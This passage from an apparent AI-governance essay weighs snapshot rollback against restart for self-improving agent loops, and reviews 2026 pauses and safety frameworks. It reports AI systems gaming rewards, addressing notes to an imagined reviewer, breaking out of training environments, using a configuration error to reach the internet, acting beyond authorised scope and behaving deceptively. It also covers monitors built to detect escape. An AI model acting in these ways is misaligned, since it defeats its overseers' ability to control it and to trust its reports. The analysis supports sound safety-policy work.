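This argument supports an early snapshot at least as well as a restart. A restart removes any doubt about the date, but the new loop may develop the skill too. If half of all fresh runs develop it by iteration 200, the operators will need two runs on average to get one that doesn't. If nine in ten do, they will need ten runs on average, which would cost about $550,000 at the DGM's prices. A run without the skill at iteration 200 could still develop it by iteration 210.

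Operators who assume the worst about a cleaned archive will always choose to restart unless they are equally wary of a fresh loop.

When the records are poor, a snapshot from well before the crossing is therefore a better default than a restart. The snapshot also has to come before any sharp rise in the chance of finding the skill, like the one in Ferguson and Lalejini's Population A. Restarting makes more sense when the loop is young and little progress would be lost, or when the operators are changing the tasks or the model anyway.

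### Incentives not to report a crossing

A policy of always restarting could also discourage people from finding or reporting dangerous skills. Suppose a research team will lose $L$ entries if it reports a crossing. If it stays silent, it has a chance $d$ of being found out and then pays a penalty $P$. A team that cares only about its own costs will report if

$$dP>Lc$$

With a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty needed to keep a team honest must exceed 175c if the team would lose 35 entries by reporting, and 1,000c if it would lose all 200. A policy that removes more entries therefore needs harsher penalties or better detection. A team can also avoid a crossing without breaking the rules, by testing less often, choosing a higher threshold, or dismissing a warning as a false alarm.

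No known study has measured whether expensive rollbacks discourage people from reporting problems in AI development. Anthropic has reported, however, that human reviewers sometimes dismissed flagged training environments as false positives, which kept faulty environments in use longer. It doesn't explain why. Environments were arriving faster than its systems could vet them, so overwork is as plausible a reason as reluctance to lose the environments. The company has since been tightening the conditions for dismissing a flag.

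OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that makes pausing the default. The most serious alerts go to the company's safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

A similar rule would suit an open-ended loop, because pausing sets the team back much less than deleting. An alarm could automatically stop the loop and quarantine the suspect entry. People who don't depend on the archive for their own work could then decide how much to delete. The team would lose a few hours if it reported a false alarm, and it would have less influence over the outcome of a real one.

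Companies face the same problem with their competitors. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if it could no longer control them, but removed that commitment in February 2026. OpenAI has since said that its own pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It proposed that all developers prove their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed capability limits, so that a cautious company would fall less far behind. The proposal doesn't specify the limits or what would count as proof.

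In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly suggested that companies stop at a common capability ceiling until they can monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). One measure he proposed for the ceiling is how well a model predicts text. A model can gain abilities in later training without any change in that measure, so a dangerous skill could appear below the ceiling.

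### What developers did in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described stopping conventional training runs, in which a company adjusts one network's weights on a large set of tasks. Neither described deleting entries from an archive, but their decisions show what developers have been willing to discard and what they changed before continuing.

The closest case to a rollback was in February, when Anthropic undid three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to pile up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits and changed the environments so the model wouldn't learn them again.

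This response changed both the weights and the tasks. It also lost little training, because Anthropic noticed the habits within days. But the habits were attempts to game the reward, which are easier to see in a model's ordinary output than a hidden ability to break into networks. Anthropic doesn't report any forward runs comparing the restored checkpoint with a control, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from the rollback and how much from the new tasks.

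In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them, including opportunities to cheat and tasks that didn't work, and readmitted the affected environments only after fixing them. This was closer to filtering a task generator's output than to rolling back the generator, since the company kept most of the tasks.

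Anthropic paused again after its models' break-ins came to light in July. For several weeks, it stopped training unreleased models in higher-risk environments while it built a monitor to detect attempts to probe or escape those environments. By August 31, most of its reinforcement learning had resumed. Some environments still needed manual review, and others needed an improved monitor.

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while it trained and tested smaller ones. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI resumed the large run on August 28 after introducing new security and safety requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. It described stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment training, but did not mention returning the model to an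 earlier checkpoint.

These pauses were expensive even though the companies discarded little. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on the two companies' responses, calls the pauses partial and suggests that stopping training environments probably cost Anthropic much more than stopping cyber evaluations.

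OpenAI had to stop training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company had teams of agents attack its research systems, then repaired the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. The repairs made escape harder but didn't remove anything the model had learned. The equivalent in an open-ended loop would be to resume with the contaminated archive inside a more secure container.

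Later that month, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model gave up less easily on hard tasks but didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope or tell users clearly what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. Press reports, including Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026), described the release as cancelled, while OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its standards.

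Withdrawing a release protects users but doesn't change the model's weights. If OpenAI built a replacement from the same base model, it would discard whatever the later training had added. That would resemble restarting a loop with the same variation operator. This could remove the deceptive behaviour if the later training caused it, but any skill already present in the base model would remain.

### What safety frameworks specify

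AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out how they will respond to dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these frameworks include conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards are inadequate. No known framework specifies a rollback depth, meaning how much training or how much of an archive a developer must discard after a model crosses a capability threshold.

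OpenAI's framework comes closest to covering a model that crosses a capability threshold during training. It requires safeguards during development for any model with "Critical" capability, the highest level (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI applied this requirement to GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the withheld model. The company kept Astra's ability to find and exploit security flaws and restricted access to it. Operators who consider a skill useful in the right hands may likewise prefer to contain it instead of rolling back.

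OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. The assessment might not cover a dangerous agent that never leaves a research archive.

Anthropic's current policy relies on published goals and regular risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the goals are not hard commitments, although Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them. One former goal included checking a sample of Anthropic's training data and rewards against the principles it sets for its models. Anthropic stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing that its other reviews had missed, according to *Previous goals* (2026).

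Some frameworks specify who takes part in the decision. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a comparison of three companies, quotes Google DeepMind's requirement that corporate governance bodies approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. Such a body could also decide how far to roll back, if the people running the loop give it the records and snapshots it needs.

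Companies also largely decide for themselves when to resume. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than fix the length of a pause in advance. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her view, warned that market pressure would influence how long the pauses lasted.

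Operators could limit that pressure by writing a default into their framework before the loop starts. For example, they could commit to restoring the last complete snapshot taken at least a set number of iterations before the first dangerous entry, and to readmitting later entries only if they have full records and pass a hazard test. A team that wanted a shallower rollback would then have to justify it with evidence from forward runs.
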